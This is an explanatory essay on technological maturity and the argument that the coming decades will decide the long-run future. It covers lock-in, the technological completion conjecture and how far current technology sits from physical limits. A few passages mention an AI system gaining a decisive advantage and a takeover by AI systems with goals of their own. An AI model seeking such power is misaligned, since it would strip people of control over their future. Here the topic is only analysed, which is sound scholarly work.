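# Technological maturity and the argument that the coming decades are decisive

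## The argument in five premises and where it came from

Technological maturity is the condition of a civilization that has nearly every capability the laws of nature allow. Humanity has not reached it, but several philosophers and AI researchers think the prospect of it makes the coming decades unusually important. They start from the observation that new weapons, machines and media have repeatedly changed who held power and what people believed. If AI systems took over research, they might make most of the remaining discoveries within years or decades. After that, no new invention would unseat whoever was in charge, and the values and institutions of that time could last as long as civilization does. People alive shortly before that point would have more influence on the long-run future than almost anyone before or after them.

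The argument has five premises:

1. A ceiling on technology exists.
2. AI that automates research would bring civilization near the ceiling within years or decades, and this could start soon.
3. Near the ceiling, the prevailing values and distribution of power tend to last.
4. Which values and powers prevail is still open, and the possible results differ greatly in value.
5. People alive now can predictably influence the result.

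If invention has an end and AI research brings that end close, new technology will stop causing upheaval within the lifetimes of people now living, after doing so throughout recorded history. If values and power then tend to stay where they are, the state of the world at that time will carry forward. For the coming decades to be decisive, more than one such state must also be possible, and the possible states must differ greatly in worth.

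People must also be able to influence the outcome in a direction they can foresee. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it. That person would have lived at a pivotal time without having any meaningful influence, because they could not have foreseen where their actions would lead.

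The premises need not be certain, but doubts about them compound. To use invented numbers, someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, the total would be about 8 per cent. Given the stakes, odds of that size might well justify a good deal of effort, but they would not justify stating flatly that the coming decades are decisive.

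The argument also doesn't require all technological progress to end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that a civilization need only run out of inventions that could cause large shifts of power. Discoveries in pure mathematics or cooking could continue forever without affecting the argument. They also think that a sufficiently determined group could stabilize its values using AI of roughly human ability, so a version of the conclusion would hold even if the technological ceiling were very far off. That version depends on somebody trying to make values last, whereas near the ceiling, power-shifting inventions, one of the main things that used to dislodge values, would be gone anyway.

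### Longtermism, the hinge of history, AGI and the intelligence explosion

Longtermism is a particular concern for how the long-run future goes, usually on the ground that most of the people and value there will ever be probably lie in it. By MacAskill's figures, Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even at one billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would still be to come. Someone who cared only about the next thousand years could also accept all five premises, but with much less at stake.

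The moral philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the "hinge of history", meaning the most decisive period for humanity. On MacAskill's more precise definition, we live at the hinge if a given amount of money or work, spent directly instead of invested, would do more expected good now than at any other time, past or future.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, including research. Authors define the threshold differently. Finnveden and colleagues assume a system that performs all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require it to outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The argument about maturity depends on whether the system can do research.

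An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The term covers only progress in AI, which may or may not spill over into medicine, energy and manufacturing. Civilization approaches technological maturity only if that spillover happens.

### How the argument took shape

Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and gave this as the reason why the ethics of future generations was the most important part of moral theory. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that the world had never changed as fast, and that people would soon have greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. As MacAskill notes, Parfit asserted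 this in passing, and his books contain no argument for it. He contributed the idea that one short period might outweigh all the others, and gave fast technological change as the reason to suspect that it is ours. He doesn't mention AI or a ceiling on technology in these passages, and the period he had in mind was centuries long.

The idea of a technological ceiling came from Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research and development do not effectively cease, civilization will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding one field over another would then change when capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do. Bostrom wrote that how people use these capabilities may depend on the order in which technologies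 arrive, the legal and cultural frameworks around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. He thus already treated the end point for capability as fixed and nearly everything else as open, but he drew no conclusion from this about the coming decades.

A shorter chapter by Bostrom from the same year, also called *The Future of Humanity*, came closer. He described a singleton, a world order with one independent agent at the top. In the past, a country that stopped growing would sooner or later face a stronger neighbour able to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no neighbours, and new surveillance technology might make it safe from revolt as well. He also pictured a civilization spreading from Earth as a sphere that would look simple and predictable from outside, while the kinds of lives within it depended on initial conditions. He concluded that it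 was "conceivable" that choices in this century could have extensive consequences.

Bostrom defined technological maturity in a 2013 article on existential risk as, roughly, near-maximal economic productivity and control over nature. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the first AI system far beyond human ability might well gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that its goals would then determine how humanity's descendants use all the resources they can ever reach. MacAskill calls this the Value Lock-In view and stresses how abrupt the process could be in Bostrom's account, where a self-improving system could outthink the rest of humanity combined within days or weeks.

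Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, combined these ideas into a single argument in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI that automates science could set off a productivity explosion by 2100, which could quickly produce a "technologically mature" civilization able to settle the galaxy, and that whoever ran the expansion might be able to lock in the settlements' values for billions of years. He estimated a chance of more than 10 per cent that such AI would exist by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

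Karnofsky also responded to the suspicion that any such claim about one's own era is a delusion of grandeur. He wrote that if everything happened as he described but took 500 years, or even 100,000, the difference from his own timeline would not fill a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that our era is special at all, but it does little to support a claim about decades. He granted as much when he wrote that the slower timeline lacks the same urgency for people now alive. In supplementary posts he listed lock-in, the step from a powerful civilization to a permanent one, among the weak points of the series.

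Finnveden and colleagues took up that step a year later and turned it into three claims about what AGI would make feasible:

- People could store very detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them.
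- Such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind its founding and it had the means to defend itself.

All three concern feasibility, and the authors say little about likelihood. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. In their account, maturity is only one of four conditions that might together make the world's values settle without anyone making a special effort.

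MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focused mainly on how fast the process would be and what anyone can do about it. They argue that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly about new weapons, concentrated power, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. They reject the view, common among people who expect superhuman AI, that everything depends on whether developers can make such systems pursue the intended goals, since those systems could then solve the remaining problems. They argue that some decisions will come before such help exists, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the intelligence explosion begins. If they are right, people alive now have work to do that can't be left to AI.

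Later in the same year, MacAskill (2025) brought technological maturity back into the argument in *Better Futures*. He compares history's constant change to a roulette wheel, which keeps spinning until the ball drops into a slot. New technology is one thing that has kept history changing, and at maturity it would run out. He thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilization's whole span. In 2020 he had concluded that the hinge of history claim was quite unlikely to be true. But he was then testing whether people now alive are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of perhaps a trillion trillion, and he thought informal arguments far too weak to overcome odds that long. The five premises require only that a lasting settlement is coming and that people now can affect it, so his two positions conflict less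 than they seem to.

### Where rival views part company with it

Finnveden and colleagues compare their view of the long run with four alternatives. In the first, humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years, so no set of values can last in the relevant sense, though even 100,000 years under one settled order would be a very long time. In the second, competition pushes intelligent life toward maximal reproduction wherever it starts from, so the outcome was never open. In the third, moral reflection reliably leads any intelligent species to the same higher goal. The outcome is again fixed, but this is a far more comforting thought, since it would hardly matter who held power when invention ended. In the fourth, the future stays unpredictable forever because intelligent beings keep changing their minds, so values don't persist. Finnveden and colleagues think the fourth is unlikely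 but allow that one can argue reasonably for any of the other three.

Other critics accept that humanity will reach technological maturity but disagree about when. On Karnofsky's slower timeline, the only difference is that AI will not get us there soon. A static view goes further. On this view, politics and gadgets change but the basic terms of human life do not. Bostrom found this implausible, since it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition just when things seem to be changing faster than ever.

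The argument's practical implications depend heavily on the claim that the decisive period is coming soon, as MacAskill's 2020 work shows. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, and people two centuries from now will probably know much more about how to use it. If the decisive period is that far away, a person who cares about the long run does better to save, or to recruit successors, than to act today.

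### A different claim from the one about extinction

Much of the writing on the hinge of history is about survival. Parfit thought that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", when a species has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned restraint. On that view, the present is decisive because humanity may not survive it. The argument from technological maturity instead assumes a long future and concerns what that future will be like.

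A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might think extinction very unlikely this century and still expect a lasting settlement of power, or think the century extremely dangerous and expect values to keep drifting for as long as anyone survives. The evidence also differs, because estimates of the danger from engineered viruses or nuclear war do not bear on whether institutions can last a million years. But if the yearly risk of extinction stays high indefinitely, no order will last long, and settling its character matters less.

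MacAskill illustrates the difference in scale with round numbers close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and that the future that follows would be worth, on average, 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Raising the surviving futures to the best level would gain 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. This result depends on the guess that futures fall far short of the best by default, the same guess as in the fourth premise, that the possible outcomes differ greatly in value. The calculation also leaves out how hard each kind of work is, which MacAskill regards as the strongest objection to his position. He concludes that the two causes have roughly similar priority.

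A takeover by AI systems with goals of their own could fall under either of the two claims. MacAskill's calculation counts it, like extinction, as a near-total loss. But a takeover would probably leave a civilization run by AI systems, and how good that civilization would be is a question about the quality of the future, as is the question of which country will come to dominate the others.

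## What technological maturity means and whether there is a ceiling

Bostrom's 2013 definition of maturity requires capabilities that give a civilization a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". It depends on what a civilization can do, whatever devices it uses. Because the level only has to be "close" to the maximum, a mature civilization could still be improving its batteries by a fraction of a per cent.

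MacAskill has a simpler definition, on which a civilization is mature when it has invented all the major technologies. Because he counts inventions rather than measuring performance as Bostrom does, the two definitions can give different results. Suppose engineers know ten ways of making very cheap electricity but have missed an eleventh that is no cheaper. Bostrom would call them mature in electricity generation. MacAskill would do so only if the eleventh way is not "major". If a technology is major only when it would noticeably add to what people can do, the two definitions mostly give the same results.

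The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses the term more loosely, for the stage at which exponential economic growth levels off into an S-curve. But growth can level off for reasons unrelated to invention, such as a shrinking population. And a civilization with nothing left to invent could keep growing for a very long time by settling new star systems.

### Know-how and build-out

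Bostrom uses "technology" to mean useful information that people can pass on to one another, such as language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. A tractor is, strictly speaking, physical capital, and the technology is the information needed to make tractors. Under this definition, a civilization could be technologically mature while owning few of the machines it knows how to make.

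A Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting a star and catching most of its light, shows how large the gap between know-how and build-out can be. A civilization could have tested designs for the collectors, the factories to make them and the machines to mine the raw material, but still run its cities on its old power stations because it had not yet launched a collector. It would have reached the ceiling for solar energy in know-how while barely starting the build-out. MacAskill's version would count this civilization as mature. Bostrom's could be read either way, because the civilization has attained the capability in one sense but its productivity is nowhere near the maximum.

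A civilization could also build on an enormous scale before reaching technological maturity. For example, it could surround its star with collectors that waste most of the light, and still have plenty left to invent.

The difference matters to the argument because complete know-how would not by itself end upheaval. If two rival powers both had the designs for the swarm, the one that started building first might soon have many times its rival's energy, and the balance of power would shift without any new invention. The two notions are less separate in practice than in the example, because engineers find the flaws in a design by building it, so some construction has to happen before anyone knows how to build it properly.

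### Superintelligence, abundance, complete science and the Kardashev scale

Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in practically all intellectual work. Bostrom calls it the last invention humans would need to make, since it could make the others. That makes it a likely route to technological maturity. But a superintelligence switched on tomorrow would start with today's laboratories, factories and scientific data, so the civilization around it would not yet be mature.

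Technological maturity does not guarantee material abundance either. Bostrom points out that people who had moved their minds onto computers could copy themselves without limit, so their population might soon outgrow its resources unless someone restricted copying. Each mind might then have barely enough to keep running, even with the best possible technology. A tyrant with that technology could also choose to keep everyone else poor.

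A complete science would be neither necessary nor sufficient for technological maturity. People brewed beer and bred cattle for thousands of years without knowing about yeast or genes, so people can have a capability before they can explain it. And someone who knows every law governing a system may still be unable to design anything useful with it, just as a person can know the rules of chess and play badly.

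The Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, ranks civilizations by energy use. In its usual form, a Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. The scale measures what a civilization has built, so the civilization that knows how to build a Dyson swarm but has not built one would fall short of Type I, although its technology would be good enough for Type II.

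### What a mature civilization could do

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a mature civilization could build structures that capture a star's light and probes that travel to other stars and copy themselves there. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) writes that at technological maturity, machines would make human labour obsolete and human nature would become "entirely malleable". He expects a mature civilization to be able to reverse ageing, enhance thinking, supply any sensory experience and precisely set mood, motivation and personality. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom regards the end of paid work as a relatively superficial problem. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would lose its practical point. For example, tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing could give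 someone a new language without any study.

Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out how a possible system would behave, even if nobody can build and test it yet. He thinks this is the best method available, though it doesn't always give a clear yes or no. The items on his list differ a great deal in how well the method supports them.

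Machines that think as well as people have the strongest case for being possible. Brains are physical systems that already think this well, and no known law makes the human brain the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. The argument also assumes that a computer could do what a brain does. Self-copying probes are more speculative. Bacteria build copies of themselves from raw materials, and several spacecraft are leaving the solar system, but no engineer has come close to combining the two abilities in one machine.

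Very long lives are also consistent with known physics and biology. Bostrom calculates that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old, roughly one in a thousand each year, would live about a thousand years on average. *The Unlimited Horizon, Part 2*, an essay from Roots of Progress, an organization that promotes technological progress, claims flatly that there is no biological reason why people have to age. Species age at very different rates, so the human rate is not a law of nature, but it remains an open question whether anyone can stop aging in a body that evolved to age.

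Molecular manufacturing, the assembly of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, is more contested. Cells do something like it when they build proteins. Drexler proposed doing it with rigid mechanical parts. When Bostrom wrote in 2009, researchers had studied the idea in some detail but had not agreed on whether it was feasible.

Uploading a human mind to a computer rests on still more assumptions. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain under arrays of microscopes, use software to reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, combine the network with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. The coarser the scan, the better they would have to understand the brain to fill in what it missed. No one knows how much detail the scan would need. If it worked, an upload could copy itself in minutes or hours, and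 on fast enough hardware it might live through a year in one hour. Better microscopes would not settle whether the upload would be conscious or would be the same person. Bostrom sets these questions aside because uploads would transform the economy either way.

Precise control over personality and writing new skills directly into the brain are both close to pure conjecture. Existing drugs change mood crudely, and nobody knows enough about how the brain stores skills to add one. The claim that human nature would be entirely malleable is therefore among the least supported on the list, but the argument about the coming decades does not depend on it or on any other single item.

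### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom thinks civilization would eventually get all these capabilities, if they are possible, because of the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if research and development "do not effectively cease", civilization will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Here "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A basic capability is something one can do, such as crossing an ocean within a day, not the particular aircraft used to do it.

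The words "important" and "basic" limit Bostrom's claim. A common paraphrase, in the entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, drops them and covers all the capabilities that physics allows. That version is much harder to believe, because it includes every pointless thing a machine could do. But Bostrom offers no test of importance, so a defender of the original can always dismiss a missing capability as unimportant after the fact.

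He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible but so difficult that even endless effort would not achieve it. Or people might continue research in general but never develop the only technology that provides a capability, even though they could. Against the second possibility, he argues that a capability nobody prioritizes will arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

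The comparison explains the idea well, but it assumes the point most in need of proof, since Bostrom stipulates that the box has a finite volume. Historical evidence helps only a little. People in several parts of the world invented farming and writing independently, so some capabilities plainly do not depend on one lucky inventor. But this evidence covers only things that somebody did invent, and a capability that everyone has missed leaves no record. Bostrom also offers a more modest version, in which a civilization that keeps developing technology on a broad front will obtain most of the important capabilities. That version is considerably easier to accept and is enough for the five premises.

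### Can the combinations run out?

Many inventions combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. With 20 components, there are about a million ways to combine two or more of them. With 300, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. If every new device can become a component of others, there is no limit to the number of possible technologies.

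The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, develops this thought and then argues against its extreme form. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether the same creatures would appear if evolution were run again, and Clancy asks the same about technology. He argues that small-scale versions of this experiment show that the path taken has at least a noticeable effect. The space of combinations is vast, and inventors have explored it haphazardly. A few of the options they found got an early lead, often by chance, and then attracted most of the further investment because they were ahead. If nothing else shaped technology, a second run of history could produce technology we would not recognize.

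Clancy gives several reasons not to go that far. The useful part of the space may be small even if the whole is enormous, as may be true in biology. Nature has a limited set of universal regularities, and inventors can probably find them by many paths. Humans, unlike evolution, can also survey the possibilities ahead of them. Drawing on many bodies of research, Clancy suspects that history strongly affects the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms would probably turn up eventually in some form. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question.

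If he is right, Bostrom's version of the conjecture survives, because it concerns capabilities rather than devices. Two mature civilizations might have different railway gauges and computer chips and still be able to do the same things. But the timing and order of development could still vary, and that could decide who acquires a new weapon first.

One remaining worry is that improvement might never end. Clancy mentions models in which better technologies get rarer and rarer but growth stays exponential. In a simplified case, inventors try every combination of their components, and each step up in quality is rarer than the last by a constant factor. The best result then rises with the logarithm of the number of tries. Each new component doubles the number of tries, so each raises the best result by the same amount. If the stock of components grows exponentially forever, so does the quality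 of the best technology.

But this endless growth depends on there being no best possible technology. If quality has a maximum, and combinations are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, the best of a thousand tries will on average reach 99.9 per cent of it. A huge space of designs then brings inventors to the ceiling sooner, because there are so many ways of getting near it. Engineers can design endlessly many heat engines, for instance, but the temperatures involved limit the share of heat that any of them can turn into work. Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on whether physical law caps performance, not on the number of possible inventions.

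The objection still has some force, but for a different reason. No one could ever try all the combinations of 300 components. Where good combinations are extremely rare and hard to recognize, as may be true of drugs and materials, a civilization could search for ages and still be well below what is possible.

### Can people decline an invention for good?

Humanity has sometimes decided not to develop or use a technology it could have had. In the late 1950s, American engineers began work on a spacecraft propelled by the blasts of small nuclear bombs, but the project ended in the 1960s, partly because a treaty banned nuclear explosions in space. Many countries forbid cloning human beings. If people can keep refusing such technologies, some important capabilities might never arrive even though research continues.

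Cases like these are hard to interpret, because a technology that people seem to have rejected may have been inferior. Petrol cars displaced electric ones in the early twentieth century. One explanation is that buyers thought of electric cars, which needed no hand-cranking and made only short trips, as cars for women. The other is that batteries were too weak to compete. Either way, the technology was delayed by about a century but not permanently lost. Electric cars came back once batteries improved, much as Bostrom's point about neglected routes would lead one to expect.

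Halting technological development permanently is much harder. Bostrom argues that enough people would have to turn against it, no country or underground movement could continue it, and the refusal would have to last tens of thousands of years. He adds that enforcement might defeat the purpose, because a regime that used global surveillance or mind control to stop research would already have changed the human condition about as much as the technology it feared.

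He wrote this about a general halt, and a ban on one capability would need much less. The third premise also weakens his case. If AI-run institutions could last for millions of years, as Finnveden and colleagues think feasible, such an institution could enforce a ban for just as long. Anyone who accepts that premise should doubt that every capability will arrive. That doubt does little to weaken the argument, because an invention that a stable authority keeps from everyone will not overthrow that authority. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not mean using it, so a civilization could know how to make a weapon, decline to make it and still count as mature in know-how.

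### Could research stall or civilization collapse?

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He uses "posthumanity" to mean a radical change in the human condition, such as vastly longer lives or a vastly larger population. A civilization could reach that point well before technological maturity. Two of the families would leave civilization permanently short of technological maturity.

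In a plateau scenario, technology advances somewhat beyond today's level and then stops. Bostrom sees no physical law that would cause this. A shortage of ingenuity would not cause it either if the remaining work could be divided into many feasible steps, because progress would only take longer. The work would have to be impossible to divide this way, as with a very complex system that fails unless every part is right and whose parts engineers cannot test separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety features can make complex systems more dangerous by adding complexity, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software had hit a similar barrier. Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once, which seems unlikely.

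That is a good reply about posthumanity, which needs only one open route. It gives much less support to the completion conjecture, which covers all important capabilities and would be false if an insurmountable barrier blocked even one of them. The modest version says that most capabilities will arrive, so it could be true even if such barriers blocked a few.

Recurrent collapse would mean that advanced civilization keeps falling apart and rebuilding. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that past societies collapsed because they solved problems by adding complexity, such as officials, armies and public works, until the extra burden exceeded the benefit. Every collapse so far has been local, and other societies carried on. For the pattern to repeat for ever across the whole world, Bostrom argues, its cause would have to affect every advanced civilization, withstand every attempt to counter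 it and never kill everyone. Even then, the pattern would probably end. If each cycle had a 5 per cent chance of ending in extinction or in a lasting breakthrough, the chance that the pattern was still going after 50 cycles would be about 8 per cent.

These replies are persuasive about the very long run, and Bostrom says he is leaving timescales aside. But a 500-year stall, or a collapse that took a thousand years to repair, would be consistent with his argument and would still defeat the case that the coming decades are decisive. The claim that people might reach a ceiling within decades has to rest on evidence about the speed of AI research.

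### How much has to stop

Finnveden and colleagues observe that only power-shifting inventions matter, which weakens these objections considerably. The combinations can go on for ever, and a few capabilities can stay out of reach, as long as power-shifting inventions become very rare. How rare they must be depends on how long the resulting order is supposed to last. One every 10,000 years would be slow by historical standards, but an order lasting a million years would have to survive a hundred of them.

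Such surprises are most likely to come from new physics. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that most of the underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Within about a decade others had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and relativity. Half a century later those discoveries had contributed to nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any explosive known in 1894. A ceiling calculated from known laws may therefore turn out to be too low. The possibility of new physics is a stronger reason for doubt than the number of possible gadgets, though it concerns the height of the ceiling more than its existence.

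The cause of the slowdown also matters. For most of human history, technology changed too slowly for people to notice within a lifetime, yet dynasties still rose and fell. A society that has simply lost interest in inventing is still exposed to the stronger neighbours Bostrom described, and a rebel group can restart the research. Near the ceiling, a rival that put all its effort into research would find almost nothing its opponents did not already have.

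## How far present technology is from physical limits

For many technologies, known physical laws set a maximum speed, a minimum energy use or a maximum efficiency, so it is possible to estimate how much room for improvement remains. That room ranges from almost none to a factor of trillions. The figures below are rough.

| Field | Today | Limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | about 90% efficient | 100% | 1.1 times |
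| Best gas power stations | about 64% efficient | about 84% | 1.3 times |
| Long-distance signals | 200,000 km/s in glass fibre | 300,000 km/s | 1.5 times |
| Best laboratory solar cells | about 47% efficient | about 87% | 2 times |
| Making iron and aluminium | about twice the minimum energy | the minimum | 2 times |
| Heat pumps, 10°C difference | 4 units of heat per unit of electricity | 30 units | 7 times |
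| Strength of fibres | about 7 billion pascals | about 130 billion | 20 times |
| Crushing rock | about 1% efficient | 100% | 100 times |
| Fastest spacecraft | about 190 km/s | 300,000 km/s | 1,600 times |
| Computer chips | 10¹³ calculations per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million times |
| Energy use, against sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹³ watts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 8,500 times |
| Energy use, against the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ watts | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10¹³ times |
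| AI learning efficiency | unclear | unknown | perhaps 10¹² times |
| Human lifespan | 122 years, the longest on record | none known | unknown |

The last column shows how many times better a technology could get, but not how many inventions that would take or how much anyone would gain from them.

### Fields near their limits

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, and people have been sending them since the 1890s. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower. A message to the far side of the world, some 20,000 kilometres away, takes about a tenth of a second by fibre, and the minimum along the surface is about 0.07 seconds. Nobody can repeat the improvement from ships that took weeks to signals that take a fraction of a second. People can still send more data by laying more cables, but they cannot shorten the delay much.

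A heat engine can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature at which it takes in heat and T₂ is the temperature at which it gives off heat, both measured from absolute zero. In the best gas power stations, gas enters the turbine at about 1,900 kelvin and the surroundings are at about 300, so the limit is 1 − 300/1,900, or 84 per cent. Hotter gas would raise that limit, but engineers would need turbine blades that survive it. Electric motors, pumps and hydroelectric turbines don't face this limit, and many already work at around 90 per cent efficiency.

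In metal production, the gap between present technology and physical limits can vary greatly from step to step. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the energy that the chemistry requires, and decades of effort have barely changed that. Crushing ore is much less efficient. Miners must process roughly 200 tonnes of rock to get a tonne of copper, and crushing machines put only about 1 per cent of their energy into breaking the rock.

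### Transport, materials and living things

Airliners fly at about 900 kilometres an hour, much as they did in the 1960s. The practical limit for travel around the Earth is about 7.9 kilometres a second, because anything faster would rise away from the surface unless something held it down. At that speed a passenger could reach the far side of the world in 42 minutes instead of 22 hours. Astronauts have travelled about that fast since 1961, so cost and safety explain the thirtyfold gap better than a lack of know-how does. Between stars, the limit is the speed of light. The fastest spacecraft, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06 per cent of it by falling towards the Sun, and at that speed would need more than 6,000 years to reach the nearest other star.

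The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how strong it can be. A flawless sheet of carbon one atom thick can withstand a pull of about 130 billion pascals, while the best commercial carbon fibres break at about 7 billion. Large objects always contain flaws where cracks can start, so nobody knows how much of this roughly 20-fold gap engineers could ever close in a bridge or an aircraft.

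Biology has few limits that anyone can calculate. One is for ordinary photosynthesis, which has a theoretical maximum efficiency of roughly 5 per cent, whereas a typical field turns about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight falling on it into food. No one has found a corresponding maximum for lifespan, but there seems to be a lot of room for improvement. The longest human life on record is 122 years, while one clam lived for about 500.

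### Computation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat for each bit of information it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Experimenters confirmed the bound in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

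Comparing this bound with a chip requires an estimate of how many bits each calculation erases. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about 10 in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to produce one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, some 3 million times the roughly 10¹³ they estimate for today's chips.

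*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a lower starting figure of 1.4 to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit calculations per joule for the best chips of October 2024. If a 16-bit calculation erases about 20 bits, the gap is at least 7 million-fold. The choice of starting figure therefore changes the answer by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the gap.

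A single switch in a chip is much closer to the bound. It uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which is about 3,500 times Landauer's minimum. The gap is wider for a whole chip partly because one multiplication takes many switches, and partly because chips use much of their energy to move data. A 16-bit calculation uses about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each), while fetching one bit from memory uses about 5,000, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Better logic circuits alone would therefore not bring a chip near the limit. Forethought reports an Epoch estimate that present chip technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement. The further improvement needed to reach the limit, about 15,000-fold, would have to come from some other kind of hardware.

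The human brain shows that matter can compute more efficiently than today's chips do. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* gives figures of about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or about 10¹⁵ per joule. That is 100 times better than Forethought's figure for chips, but still about 30,000 times below the limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the brain's power as about 20 watts, which would halve its advantage over chips. The brain's calculation rate is much more uncertain than its power use.

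Landauer's bound may not be the final limit either, since it applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that programmers can make any computation reversible, but that the early general methods greatly increase either the memory or the time it needs. Quantum mechanics sets a separate and much higher limit, which *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) puts at about 3 × 10³³ operations per joule. That limit concerns how fast a machine containing a given amount of energy can run, so it implies little about the heat a practical computer must give off.

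### Learning algorithms

Better software would get more out of the same chips, but no formula like Landauer's gives the limit. A given computer can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best at any given task, but nobody knows how well it would perform.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They compare the estimated 10²⁴ calculations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime with the roughly 10²⁹ they assume it would take to train GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released when they wrote. They also assume that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person.

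The result depends heavily on that assumption about capability. If a model knows far more than any one person, its 10²⁹ calculations produced more learning than the comparison assumes, and it is less inefficient than the ratio suggests. If it cannot do what a person does, it is more inefficient. The comparison also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce, while a model starts from random numbers and has to learn everything from data. Counting some of evolution's work as part of human learning would shrink the gap, perhaps by a lot.

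Human learning is probably not the best possible, however. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and the material could be better. If the rules that govern AI training also apply to brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a person sees in a lifetime to make the best use of its size. Brains are also limited by living cells. Software can learn to recognize a shape once and use that knowledge in every part of an image, but a brain can't copy what it has learned from one set of connections to another. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that learning could improve beyond the human level by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. Multiplied by the earlier factor of 100,000, this gives 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and Forethought takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 10¹².

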